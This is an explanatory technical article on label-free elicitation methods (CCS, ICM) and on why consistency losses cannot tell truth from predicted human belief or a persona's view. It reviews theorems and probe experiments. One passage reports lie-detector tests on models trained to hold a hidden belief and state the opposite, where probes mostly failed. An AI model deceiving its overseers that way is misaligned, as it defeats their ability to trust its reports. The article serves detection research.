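# What label-free methods find: truth, predicted human belief, or a persona's view

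## What do label-free methods optimise, and what could they find?

Label-free methods use a language model to mark statements as true or false, or answers as better or worse, without any answers supplied by people. Researchers also call the field unsupervised elicitation. These methods search the possible labelings of a set of items for the most coherent one, on the assumption that the correct labeling is more coherent than most alternatives.

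Developers usually make a language model useful by training it to imitate answers people write, or to produce answers people prefer when they compare two. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, point out that imitation can teach a model common misconceptions, and that training for high ratings can teach it errors the raters cannot detect. They attribute these problems to the training objective rather than the model's abilities, so they doubt that larger models alone will fix them. If nobody can check a long proof or a large program, human labels on it are partly guesses, and a model fitted to them learns to guess the way people do. One response is easy-to-hard generalization, in which researchers train on easy items with reliable labels and hope the result carries over to hard ones. Another is to use no labels at all, as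 label-free methods do.

### Pretrained models, activations and probes

A pretrained model, or base model, is a language model trained only to predict text, most of it written by humans. Predicting this text well requires a lot of information about the world. For example, a model that has information about the boiling point of water can better predict how a sentence about it will end. Predicting well also requires information about the writers, including what they get wrong.

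While a model reads, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. Researchers can record the list at the last word of a text and treat it as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property of the text from that point. The usual kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space, and the probe measures how far along that direction the text lies. Fitting a probe is routine when labels are available.

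### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues' method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), fits a probe without labels by using the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be correct answers to a clear-cut question. CCS turns each question $q_i$ into a contrast pair, one text $x_i^+$ ending in "Yes" and one text $x_i^-$ ending in "No", such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It then runs the model on both texts and records the activations $\phi(x_i^+)$ and $\phi(x_i^-)$.

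One of these texts is true and the other false, which is the difference CCS is after. But one also ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and a probe could separate them perfectly on that ground alone. So CCS subtracts from every "Yes" activation the average $\mu^+$ of all the "Yes" activations, and does likewise with the "No" activations:

$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+)=\phi(x_i^+)-\mu^+,\qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-)=\phi(x_i^-)-\mu^-$$

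This normalisation step removes whatever all the "Yes" texts share. (Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations, though they call that inessential.)

The probe is $p(x)=\sigma(\theta^{\top}\tilde\phi(x)+b)$, with weights $\theta$, constant $b$ and squashing function $\sigma$. Training adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ to minimise this loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$\underbrace{\left[p(x_i^+)-(1-p(x_i^-))\right]^2}_{\text{consistency}}+\underbrace{\min\{p(x_i^+),\,p(x_i^-)\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

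The loss needs both its consistency term and its confidence term. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything has a consistency loss of 0, because its outputs for the two halves of each pair add up to 1, but it has a confidence loss of 0.25. A probe that outputs 0 for everything has a confidence loss of 0 but a consistency loss of 1. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total loss of only 0.01. The loss comes near zero only when one half of the pair scores close to 1 and the other close to 0.

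To answer a question, CCS averages $p(x_i^+)$ and $1-p(x_i^-)$ and answers "yes" if the result exceeds 0.5. But the loss stays the same if the two values in every pair are swapped, so CCS sorts the questions into two groups without determining which group is "yes". In their tests, Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, which uses one bit of information from the labels. They also describe a way to choose without labels, which works only if the model handles "and" correctly. If CCS puts two statements in opposite groups, exactly one of them is true, so the statement joining them with "and" must be false, and the group CCS puts it in is the false one.

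Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Reading the answer off the model's output, adjusted to balance the two answers, averaged 67.2%, and a probe trained on true labels averaged 83.7%.

### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, work with the model's predictions instead of its activations. Their internal coherence maximization (ICM) puts items and provisional labels together in one long prompt and measures how well the pretrained model predicts each label from all the others. For a labeled set $D$ this gives the mutual predictability:

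$$\mathcal P_\theta(D)=\sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the pretrained model, $x_i$ for an item and $y_i$ for its label. The sum is high when the labels follow a single pattern that the model can pick up. Unfortunately "everything is true" is a pattern too. ICM therefore counts contradictions:

$$\mathcal I(D)=\sum_i\sum_j c(x_i,y_i,x_j,y_j)$$

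The function $c$ has to equal 1 when two labels clash and 0 when they do not (the paper's wording suggests the reverse, but the formula below subtracts the count). The rules are simple ones, for instance that two different answers to one sum cannot both be right, or that if reply A is better than reply B then B is not better than A. The full score is

$$U(D)=\alpha\,\mathcal P_\theta(D)-\mathcal I(D)$$

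where $\alpha$ sets the balance between the terms. Wen and colleagues start it at 50 and sometimes lower it to 20 or 30 to speed up the search.

They also ran the search without the logical consistency part. On Alpaca, a dataset of paired assistant replies, it nearly always gave every item the same label. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the results got only moderately worse. They conclude that mutual predictability accounts for most of the method's performance.

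A set of $n$ items has $2^n$ labelings, far too many to score one by one. ICM approximates the best one with a search modelled on simulated annealing, a technique that tolerates some bad moves early on and fewer later:

1. Label a few items at random (eight usually works well) and repair any contradictions among them.
2. Pick an item, labeled or not, with a strong preference for unlabeled ones that have a logical tie to items already labeled. Give it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, given the rest of the set.
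3. If this causes a contradiction, try every consistent combination of labels for the two clashing items and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Compare the new total score with the old. If it rose, keep the change. If it fell by an amount $d$, keep the change with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on.
5. Go back to step 2. On average the search needs two to four rounds per item.

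Repairing contradictions before comparing scores lets a correct new label overturn wrong ones already in the set. The acceptance rule is still strict, because each new label adds the logarithm of a probability to the sum. That logarithm is never positive, so a label raises the score only by making the other labels easier to predict. If a new label has probability 0.9 and doesn't change the other terms, the score drops by about 5.3 when $\alpha$ is 50. The search would keep that label 59% of the time in its first round and less than 2% of the time in its thousandth.

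Wen and colleagues give an example with four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests. Four labelings are logically consistent. Mutual predictability favours the one in which honesty and correct code are both more harmless, because of what the model has learned about the word "harmless". The wording of the task can therefore determine which side is labeled "true", which the CCS loss leaves open.

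Much of ICM's procedure may be unnecessary. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, tested simpler methods that keep only some of its ingredients. One of them labels items with a prompt, puts those labels into the next prompt, and repeats. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, report that this method produces labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less compute. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such methods to be similar: ICM, this kind of bootstrapping, and debate between models all optimise, exactly or approximately, the joint likelihood of a model's answers under the pretrained model. A set of labels therefore scores well if a system built to predict human writing gives the whole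 set high probability.

### What the search could return

The hope is that a label-free method will find the truth, meaning the labeling that matches the facts. No label-free method can guarantee this, because its only inputs are the items and the model. If two worlds differed in a fact that left no trace in the training text, the model would be the same in both. The method would then give a claim about that fact the same label in both worlds, and the label would be wrong in one of them.

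The best available target is therefore the model's own estimate, the answer best supported by what the model has learned, whether or not the model outputs it. Wen and colleagues tested this limit with a poem-ranking task in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. No model could know about this private preference, and ICM did no better than chance. A weak model is also a problem. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), ICM's labels made the small model OLMo-3-7B perform worse on three of four datasets than it did with no examples.

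The clause "whether or not the model outputs it" matters because a pretrained model continues text, and the likely continuation of some texts is false. Burns and colleagues put absurd answers in front of their questions (telescopes work by eye beams, the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon). For one model, UnifiedQA, the accuracy of the outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is only limited evidence that a model retains correct information when its outputs are false. A prefix of correct answers had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the strangeness of the prompt rather than its falsity. Burns and colleagues add that CCS needs a model that can judge a statement and does so while processing it, and they do not know when that happens.

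A search can also find the human-belief labeling, which consists of the labels the model predicts a typical human would give, or the view of a persona, a particular speaker or character the model can imitate. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, argue that a model of internet text benefits from features that track superstitions and the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people. These beliefs follow the same logical rules as truth. For example, someone who believes the Earth is flat also denies that it is round.

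Researchers disagree about how many of these truth-like features a model holds. Huben (2022), in *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, describes Burns as expecting about three in an advanced model, representing the views of a human, a well-behaved superhuman system and a misaligned one. Huben expects hundreds, because language models are so good at role-play, and Farquhar and colleagues also expect many. If there are only three, one or two extra tests might be enough to identify the right one. Sorting through hundreds that disagree in complicated ways would take far more information. Both positions rest on guesses about what helps a model predict text, not on a count of features.

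Finally, the search may return a feature that has nothing to do with anyone's opinion on the question. Canavan and colleagues test several such features, including extra punctuation and verb tense.

### Six statements, five labelings

The table shows how these candidates differ for an imaginary model. The persona is a man who denies the Moon landings but otherwise believes what most people believe. The irrelevant feature is whether the statement mentions a non-human animal.

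| Statement | Truth | Model's own estimate | Human belief | Persona | Mentions an animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People have walked on the Moon. | True | True | True | False | False |
| Whales are mammals. | True | True | True | True | True |
| In botany, a banana is a berry. | True | True | False | False | False |
| The colour red makes bulls angry. | False | False | True | True | True |
| People use only a tenth of their brains. | False | False | True | True | False |
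| 8,633 is a prime number. | False | True | True | True | False |

The model itself gets the last row wrong, because 8,633 looks prime but is 89 × 97. The human-belief column matches the truth on only two of the six statements, fewer than the animal column, because the set contains so many misconceptions. On everyday questions, human belief would match the truth almost everywhere, so the two labelings would be hard to tell apart.

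Now apply the negation check. Turn each statement into a contrast pair, give the "Yes" half the label in the table and give the "No" half the opposite. For the bulls, the truth column gives $p(x^+)=0$ and $p(x^-)=1$. The consistency loss is $[0-(1-1)]^2=0$, and the confidence loss is $\min\{0,1\}^2=0$. The human-belief column gives $p(x^+)=1$ and $p(x^-)=0$, and the losses are $[1-(1-0)]^2=0$ and $\min\{1,0\}^2=0$. Every cell in the table produces one of these two cases. All five columns therefore reach a CCS loss of exactly zero, the animal column included, and Farquhar and colleagues prove that the same holds for any yes-or-no feature of the questions. (A real probe only approaches zero, and it can only find features that lie along some direction in the activations.)

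ICM's contradiction count does not separate the columns either, because even if the set includes each statement and its negation, no column marks both as true. Only mutual predictability is left to separate them. Wen and colleagues offer it in answer to the complaint that too many features satisfy the logic, and it does penalise labelings in which the model can find no pattern. But "what most people would say" is a pattern, and a model trained on what people have written should be good at continuing it.

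## Why can consistency not separate truth from an estimate of human belief?

Labeling statements by estimated human belief gives the same CCS loss as labeling them by truth, and two theorems by Farquhar and colleagues show how far this problem extends.

### Every yes-or-no feature reaches the lowest loss

Let $h$ be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question $q_i$. It could give the correct answer, the answer most people would give, or the result of a coin toss. Now define a probe by

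$$p(x_i^+)=h(q_i),\qquad p(x_i^-)=1-h(q_i)$$

The first theorem states that this probe has the lowest possible CCS loss and answers every question as $h$ does. To prove it, substitute the two outputs into the loss:

$$\text{consistency: }\big[h(q_i)-(1-(1-h(q_i)))\big]^2=0,\qquad \text{confidence: }\min\{h(q_i),\,1-h(q_i)\}^2=0$$

Since $h(q_i)$ is either 0 or 1, one of the two numbers in the brackets is always 0, which makes the confidence term zero. Both terms are squares, so neither can be negative and no probe can score lower. The probe's final answer is the average $\tfrac12[h(q_i)+(1-(1-h(q_i)))]$, which equals $h(q_i)$.

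Twenty questions allow 1,048,576 different choices of $h$, one for each possible set of answers. All of them tie at zero, including the one that gives the true answers.

### Any probe can be turned into any other at the same loss

Since a trained probe only approaches zero loss, truth might still have an advantage among imperfect probes. The second theorem rules that out too.

The theorem needs a small correction to the loss. Suppose a probe outputs 0.9 for the "Yes" text and 0.2 for the "No" text. The consistency term is $(0.9-0.8)^2=0.01$ and the confidence term is $0.2^2=0.04$, which makes 0.05. Subtracting each output from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.8, the opposite answer with the same certainty. Yet this pair costs only $0.01+0.1^2=0.02$. The confidence term rewards outputs near 0 and ignores outputs near 1, so the loss has a downward bias. For instance, a probe that gives every text the same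 output does best at 0.4, although 0.5 would be the neutral value. Farquhar and colleagues see no reason to want this bias, and they use a symmetrised confidence term:

$$\min\{p(x_i^+),\;p(x_i^-),\;1-p(x_i^+),\;1-p(x_i^-)\}^2$$

Now both pairs cost 0.02.

With this loss, take any probe $p$ and any set of answers $g$. The theorem states that another probe $p'$ gives exactly the answers in $g$ and has exactly the same loss as $p$. To build $p'$, keep both of $p$'s outputs wherever its answer already agrees with $g$, and subtract both from 1 wherever it disagrees. The flipped pairs need three checks:

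1. The consistency term becomes $[(1-p(x_i^+))-p(x_i^-)]^2$. This is the square of the same number as before with its sign reversed, so it has not changed.
2. The symmetrised confidence term takes the smallest of four numbers. Flipping only changes their order.
3. The average output changes from $\tilde p$ to $1-\tilde p$, so a "yes" becomes a "no" and the reverse. (An average of exactly 0.5 stays at 0.5, a case the published proof skips over.)

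The table applies this to three statements, turning a probe that outputs the correct answers into one that outputs the popular answers.

| Statement | Correct probe ("Yes" text, "No" text) | Popular-belief probe | Loss of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whales are mammals. | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.02 |
| In botany, a banana is a berry. | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.02 |
| The colour red makes bulls angry. | 0.3, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.2 | 0.05 |

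Both probes have an average loss of 0.03. The result doesn't really depend on the correction. Under the original loss, swapping a pair's two outputs also reverses the answer without changing the loss. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05 in either order.

### Which of these probes could training find?

The theorems show that these probes exist as mathematical functions. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a linear probe may be unable to compute some of them, and that training may not find the ones it can compute. Which probe training finds depends on inductive biases, the factors that lead a method to one solution when several fit equally well. These biases could come from the prompt, the training algorithm or the language model.

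Restricting the method to linear probes gives truth no obvious advantage over human belief, though it does make some features harder to find than others. The probe takes one text at a time, and its output has to reverse when the last word changes from "Yes" to "No". Whether the completed text is true reverses in this way, but so does whether most people would accept it, which is obviously useful to a model that predicts human writing. To sort questions by an irrelevant feature, such as whether they mention an animal, the probe needs a direction with high values for animal texts ending in "Yes" and for animal-free texts ending in "No". It is hard to see why a model would compute this, though Farquhar and colleagues did find probes that tracked irrelevant words they had planted in the prompts.

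### Why more rules would not be enough

CCS checks only the negation rule. Burns and colleagues suggest adding more consistency constraints, so suppose a method could check every rule of logic.

Let A be "in botany, a banana is a berry" and let B be "the colour red makes bulls angry". Add a third statement, "A and B". There are eight ways to label the three statements, and the rule for "and" eliminates four:

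| A | B | "A and B" | Whose view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | someone right about bananas and wrong about bulls |
| True | False | False | the truth |
| False | True | False | most people |
| False | False | False | someone wrong about bananas and right about bulls |

Adding "A or B", "if A then B" and every other combination of A and B would not eliminate any of these four labelings. The labels of A and B determine the label of each combination, so each row extends to a complete and consistent labeling. In general, $k$ logically independent statements have $2^k$ consistent labelings, however many combinations the method checks.

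Consistency cannot separate the two because the rules of logic hold in every possible situation, including ones where a misconception, such as that red enrages bulls, is true. A labeling that obeys all the rules describes a way the world could have been, and so do the beliefs of a coherent but misinformed person. Logical rules can therefore rule out only incoherent sets of beliefs.

Mathematics is an exception because its facts follow from rules. "8,633 is a prime number" contradicts "89 × 97 = 8,633", so a labeling that obeyed all the rules of multiplication must mark the first statement false. Methods in use check far fewer rules. Wen and colleagues' rule forbids accepting two different answers to the same sum, but a labeling could satisfy it by accepting one wrong answer to every sum.

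Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, extend the argument from true-or-false labels to probabilities. For any statement $x$ and any property $P$,

$$\Pr\big(x\wedge P(x)\big)+\Pr\big(\neg x\vee\neg P(x)\big)=1$$

Here $\wedge$ means "and", $\vee$ means "or" and $\neg$ means "not". If $P$ is "commonly believed", the first term is the probability that $x$ is true and commonly believed, and the second is the probability that it is false or not commonly believed. The two add up to 1, just as the probabilities of a statement and its negation do. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that even checking all the standard axioms of probability would rule out some properties but not come close to isolating truth.

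As an argument about CCS, this identity has a gap, because it pairs a property with its opposite, whereas CCS applies one probe to a statement and then to its negation. A probe for "true and commonly believed" would output 0 for "a banana is a berry", because few people believe it, and 0 for "a banana is not a berry", because that is false. The consistency loss would be 1, the worst possible. But Levinstein and Herrmann also name a simpler alternative, "believed by most people", which satisfies the consistency condition. If everyone takes a side and there is no tie, most people believe exactly one statement in each contrast pair.

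### Which group is "true"?

The CCS loss also does not determine which group of statements is true. One of A and "not A" is true and the other is false, so consistency under negation still holds after every label is reversed.

The rule for "and" fails under this reversal. "A and B" is true only when both parts are true. With the labels reversed, it would be false only when both parts are false, which is the rule for "or". For the banana and the bulls, the correct labels are true for A, false for B and false for "A and B". Reversing them makes "A and B" true while A is false, which is impossible. The contradiction appears only when A and B have different labels, which is why the test Burns and colleagues propose uses two statements from opposite groups. They note that "or" works as well, since "A or B" must be true when the two labels differ.

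Published accuracies do not rely on this test. Farquhar and colleagues, like Burns and colleagues, use labels to keep whichever of the two readings scores better, a step they call "truth-disambiguation". With this step, even a useless method can never score below 50%, and coin tosses on 400 questions, the size of most of Burns and colleagues' test sets, would average about 52%. A developer with no labels could not make this choice, so the method might return the right answers or their exact opposites.

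Settling which group is true still doesn't separate truth from human belief. Someone who denies that bananas are berries and thinks red angers bulls will also deny "bananas are berries and red angers bulls". The test finds the group of statements this person accepts, just as it would for a person with correct views.

### A probe that detected the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann also tried CCS on Meta's LLaMA 30b. Their contrast pairs were plain sentences and their negations, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". The probes reached very low losses, between 0.003 and 0.013 in the runs they report in detail, but accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%. At the model's last layer, the average output was 0.968 for ordinary sentences and 0.035 for negated ones. The probe had mostly learned to detect negation, which corresponds to setting $h$ to 1 for every question in the first theorem.

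Subtracting the averages prevents this for a linear probe, because the two kinds of sentence then have the same average score before the squashing function. But the probe that produced these figures had a hidden layer of 100 units, and such a probe can pick up differences that remain after the averages match. This is probably not the whole explanation. Levinstein and Herrmann got similar results with a variety of methods and settings, and at the eighth-last layer the probe found some other feature and scored 50.2%.

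They also doubt that CCS measures how confident a model is. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 are perfectly consistent but have a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the outputs towards 0 and 1 even if the model is unsure, so CCS can at best recover yes-or-no answers. This limits how much the laws of probability could help, since they apply to degrees of belief, which CCS loses.

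Using labels does not remove the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann trained other probes on labeled statements about animals, cities, companies and similar topics. These probes were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts they had not seen, but only 37% to 41% accurate on negated versions of such facts. When the original facts and some negated statements about companies were added to the training set, accuracy on the negated facts was still only 53% to 60%. The probes had learned something that matched truth on the training statements but not on others. Levinstein and Herrmann list many candidates for what this could be, such as "true and contains no negation" and "believed by most Westerners". Labels at least require these alternatives to agree with truth on the labeled statements, while the CCS loss doesn't require them to agree with it on any statement.

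More recent detectors have not resolved this problem. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors, two of which were activation probes, on 31 models with up to a trillion parameters. When a prompt told the model to lie, all four worked better on more capable models. But on 13 models trained to hold a hidden belief and state the opposite, both probes and a detector based on output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, and it had an advantage because Cooney had used the same reasoning to verify the beliefs. He concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

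### Are human beliefs too inconsistent to pass?

A defender of consistency checks can reply that real people hold contradictory beliefs. If so, a method that checked enough rules would reject the human-belief labeling and might be left with the true one.

Majority belief can be inconsistent even when each individual's beliefs are consistent. Suppose a third of people accept both A and B, a third accept only A, and a third accept only B. Two thirds accept A and two thirds accept B, but only one third accept "A and B". If the labels record what most people believe, A and B are each labelled true, but "A and B" is labelled false. These labels pass every negation check, so CCS would not detect the inconsistency, but a method that checked "and" would penalise them.

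A labeling close to human belief can also pass a consistency test. It takes the majority's view on basic claims and derives the rest by logic, so if most people believe A and most believe B, it labels "A and B" true even if most people reject the combined claim. This labeling satisfies all the rules while keeping all of people's mistakes about the basic facts. Richer rules would move the search from what people believe to what they would believe if they were consistent. They would correct the mistakes only in subjects like arithmetic, where the rules apply to the basic facts themselves.

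Does a language model contain anything like this tidied version? Farquhar and colleagues' view that models hold consistent features for other people's beliefs suggests that it does, though they offer only speculation that such features would defeat richer rules. One reason to agree with them is economy: to continue a conversation with someone, a model needs that person's answers to questions it has never seen them discuss, and it can work these out from a few basic beliefs. On the other hand, a model learns to predict what people actually write, contradictions included. A feature that removed all the contradictions would predict some of that text less well. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger, so the reply could turn out to be right about some models. (Researchers who study how to get models to report what they know call a reporter that gives the human answer a "human simulator".)

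Richer rules could also lead a method to reject the labeling that researchers want to find, because a model's own estimate of what is true is not perfectly consistent either. A model might accept that 8,633 is prime and, when asked separately, that 89 × 97 is 8,633. A method that demanded strict coherence would penalize this inconsistency, and could prefer the views of a simulated character who is wrong about more things but never contradicts himself.

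### The same problem with images

Farquhar and colleagues compare their result to an earlier one about images. A picture of a toy car depends on a few factors, such as the car's shape, colour and position. Researchers had hoped that a model could learn a disentangled representation from unlabeled pictures, meaning one that stores each factor in its own number. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that this is impossible in general when there are at least two factors and they vary independently.

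The idea of the proof is easiest to see with two independent factors $z_1$ and $z_2$ that both follow the standard bell curve. Mix them to form

$$u_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

The new numbers are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A process that starts from $u_1$ and $u_2$ and undoes the mixing can produce the same collection of pictures as one that starts from $z_1$ and $z_2$. But changing $z_1$ alone changes both $u_1$ and $u_2$. A method given only the pictures cannot determine which pair is the real one, even with unlimited data. Statisticians call such factors unidentifiable. Locatello and colleagues show that infinitely many such mixtures exist for any two or more independent factors, whether or not the factors follow a bell curve.

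In experiments with more than 12,000 models trained on seven datasets, the random starting point and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to identify the good models without labels. Selecting a label-free probe is similarly difficult, because a low loss does not show that the probe has found the truth.

Both proofs find a change that alters what the method was supposed to recover but leaves everything the method can measure the same. Locatello and colleagues' theorem covers every method that uses only the pictures, while Farquhar and colleagues' theorems cover only the CCS loss. They don't cover mutual predictability, for example, because it depends on the content of the statements and can differ between two equally consistent labelings.

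Locatello and colleagues think the task may still be possible in practice, because real pictures may have structure that a method can exploit. Exploiting it requires inductive biases in both the method and the data. The method must favour particular solutions, and those solutions must be the right ones for the data. Similarly, a label-free probe's training procedure must favour some features over others that are equally consistent, and truth must be the favoured feature in the model's activations.

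## What do label-free probes find when another feature competes with truth?

The CCS loss is compatible with every labeling, so experiments are needed to find out which one a probe returns. Farquhar and colleagues ran five in 2023 on three language models that are now old: T5-11B (11 billion parameters), T5-FLAN-XXL (a version of T5-11B further trained to follow instructions), and Chinchilla (70 billion parameters). Most of the questions came from three datasets. IMDb contains film reviews to classify as positive or negative, BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage, and DBpedia contains short texts to sort by topic.

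They compared CCS with two standard techniques, both applied to the difference between the activations of a contrast pair's two halves. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which these differences vary most, and the answer depends on which side of zero a question falls along that direction. K-means divides the differences into two clusters. A probe trained on correct labels served as an upper reference point and one with random weights as a lower one.

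Farquhar and colleagues ran each method with 50 random seeds and reported every run, which shows how much the result depends on the probe's starting weights. Burns and colleagues had reported only the CCS run with the lowest loss.

### Banana or shed

In the first experiment, a random half of the film-review prompts ended with the word "Banana" and the rest with "Shed". All three label-free methods classified the reviews well on Chinchilla without these words, but adding them reduced accuracy to 50%, which is chance. PCA and k-means sorted the prompts by the added word instead. CCS's results varied with the random seed, but many of its probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

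Because both halves of a contrast pair end in the same added word, these probes must have detected a combination of that word and the proposed answer, just as a probe would need to do to sort questions by whether they mention an animal. Suppose the model's activations contain a direction with these values:

| End of the text | Value | Average for this answer | Value after subtracting the average |
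|---|---|---|---|
| "positive. Banana" | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| "negative. Banana" | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| "positive. Shed" | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| "negative. Shed" | +1 | 0 | +1 |

The two halves of every pair have opposite values, so a probe along this direction can reach a very low loss. It labels every Banana prompt "positive" and every Shed prompt "negative", whatever the review says. Normalisation doesn't prevent this, because the values for each answer already average zero. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) attributes the result to directions of this kind and cites evidence that models store such combinations.

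The added words did not always win. On DBpedia, PCA and k-means still found the correct topics in Chinchilla's activations, while CCS found sometimes the topic and sometimes the word. T5-FLAN-XXL was more resistant, which Farquhar and colleagues put down to its extra training. For T5-11B on DBpedia, all the label-free methods scored around chance, although the probe trained on labels solved the task. The information seems to have been present but not prominent enough to find without labels. (The labeled probe's score comes from its own training data, so it may overstate how much was there.)

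### Alice's stated opinion

Text in real datasets rarely ends in a random "Banana" or "Shed", so the next experiment used a more natural distraction, the opinion of a fictional character called Alice. The prompt described her as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. The researchers chose her verdict on the review at random, and the prompt stated it before asking for another verdict.

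On Chinchilla, all three label-free methods predicted Alice's verdict accurately but failed to classify the reviews. The CCS seeds did not split into two groups this time. Stating her opinion once was enough to produce this result in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but T5-FLAN-XXL needed several statements, and its main results use five.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same results by detecting whether two words match, so the probes may not have found anything like a belief of Alice's. If Alice's verdict is "positive", that verdict appears twice in the half of the pair that ends in "positive" and once in the other half. A model can register a repeated word without representing anyone's opinion. According to the prompt, everyone also copies Alice, so the text is likely to continue by agreeing with her. A probe that tracked how well the last word fitted the text would therefore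 follow her verdict too.

### Alice's implied opinion

The third experiment comes closer to testing for a persona, because Alice never gives an opinion on the item in question. Each prompt contained three worked examples in which she chose between two topics for a text. In the altered version, she answered correctly unless the text was about a company. For company texts, she gave the wrong answer, and the prompt explained that she dislikes capitalism. A new text followed the examples, and in half of the prompts it was about a company.

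On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while classifying the other topics well. The probes cannot have done this by matching words, because the prompt does not include her answer to the last question. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic, even for companies, but Farquhar and colleagues argue that these methods are still vulnerable. A plot of the activations shows four clusters that a method could divide by topic or by Alice's opinion, which is a reason for caution.

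The effect also depends on the model. Probes on T5-FLAN-XXL stayed accurate with both prompts. CCS probes on T5-11B scored only about 60% on the other topics even with the ordinary prompt, apparently because they had mostly learned to detect whether a text was about a company.

Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the result on three smaller models, and they think the most likely reason is size, since Chinchilla is ten times larger. On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes were accurate and none tracked Alice's opinion of companies. But the small models could predict what Alice would say. When asked directly, Mistral-7B named the correct topic for 96% of companies after the ordinary examples and 39% after the altered ones. For Llama-3-8B, accuracy fell from 97% to 17%. If size matters here, it must affect how prominent Alice's answer is in the activations the probes read, not whether the model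 can produce it.

This failed replication is also some of the better evidence for CCS, because probes trained without labels still recovered the correct answers when Mistral-7B's outputs followed a character who was wrong.

### The wording of the prompt

The fourth experiment changed the prompt without adding a competing feature. Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla questions from TruthfulQA, each with a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was true. The first prompt contained nothing else. The second added that a Professor Smith had been told to interpret questions literally, research them carefully and avoid common myths. The third gave the same instructions without mentioning the professor.

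Both longer prompts gave higher accuracy than the plain one, especially for PCA and k-means, so the improvement did not depend on naming a character. The other models showed less systematic differences. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detected knowledge should not be sensitive to such details of the prompt, and that nobody has a principled way to choose the best one. One could reply that the instructions matter because they make the question clearer, which may have helped the model judge the answers better.

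Results from Laurito and colleagues bear on this reply. They switched from TruthfulQA to CommonClaim, another dataset of true and false claims, because they found many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous and their results on it varied too much to interpret. The table gives average accuracies for Mistral-7B.

| Method | Plain prompt | Instructions only | Instructions and professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |
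| PCA | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| Probe trained on labels | 81% | 81% | 81% |

The labeled probe did equally well with every prompt. So on this dataset, the instructions seem to have made answers already in the activations easier to find without labels, rather than giving the model better answers.

### How much does the consistency loss contribute?

The fifth experiment measured how often CCS and PCA give the same answer. Two methods that are each 70% accurate would agree on $0.7^2+0.3^2=58\%$ of yes-or-no questions even if their errors were independent. Farquhar and colleagues averaged over ten CCS seeds and found more agreement than the baseline for independent methods in every case they tested. The two methods tend to make the same mistakes, although only CCS has a consistency term in its loss.

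Scott Emmons had already argued in 2023, from Burns and colleagues' figures, that the contrast pairs account for most of the accuracy of CCS. PCA on the differences between paired texts averaged 69.2% accuracy, and another method without the CCS loss averaged 69.8%, which is 97% to 98% of the 71.2% that CCS averaged. Subtracting one half of a pair from the other removes whatever the two texts share, such as their subject and style. The remaining difference comes mainly from changing the answer, and truth is one of the few things that changes with it.

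It would be wrong to conclude that consistency plays no role. Choose a direction in the activations, and let $X$ and $Y$ be the positions of a pair's two halves along it. Normalisation makes the averages of $X$ and $Y$ zero, so the variance of the difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y)=\underbrace{E[X^2]+E[Y^2]}_{\text{confidence}}\;\underbrace{-\,2E[XY]}_{\text{consistency}}$$

where $E$ means the average over all pairs. If the halves always score +1 and −1, in either order, the variance is $1+1+2=4$. If they always score the same, both +1 or both −1, it is $1+1-2=0$. Scores of 0.2 and −0.2 give only 0.16. PCA picks the direction with the highest variance, so it too prefers features that take large, opposite values in the two halves. This is why Laurito and colleagues define a salient feature as a direction with high variance, and why they expect CCS to favour the same features as PCA.

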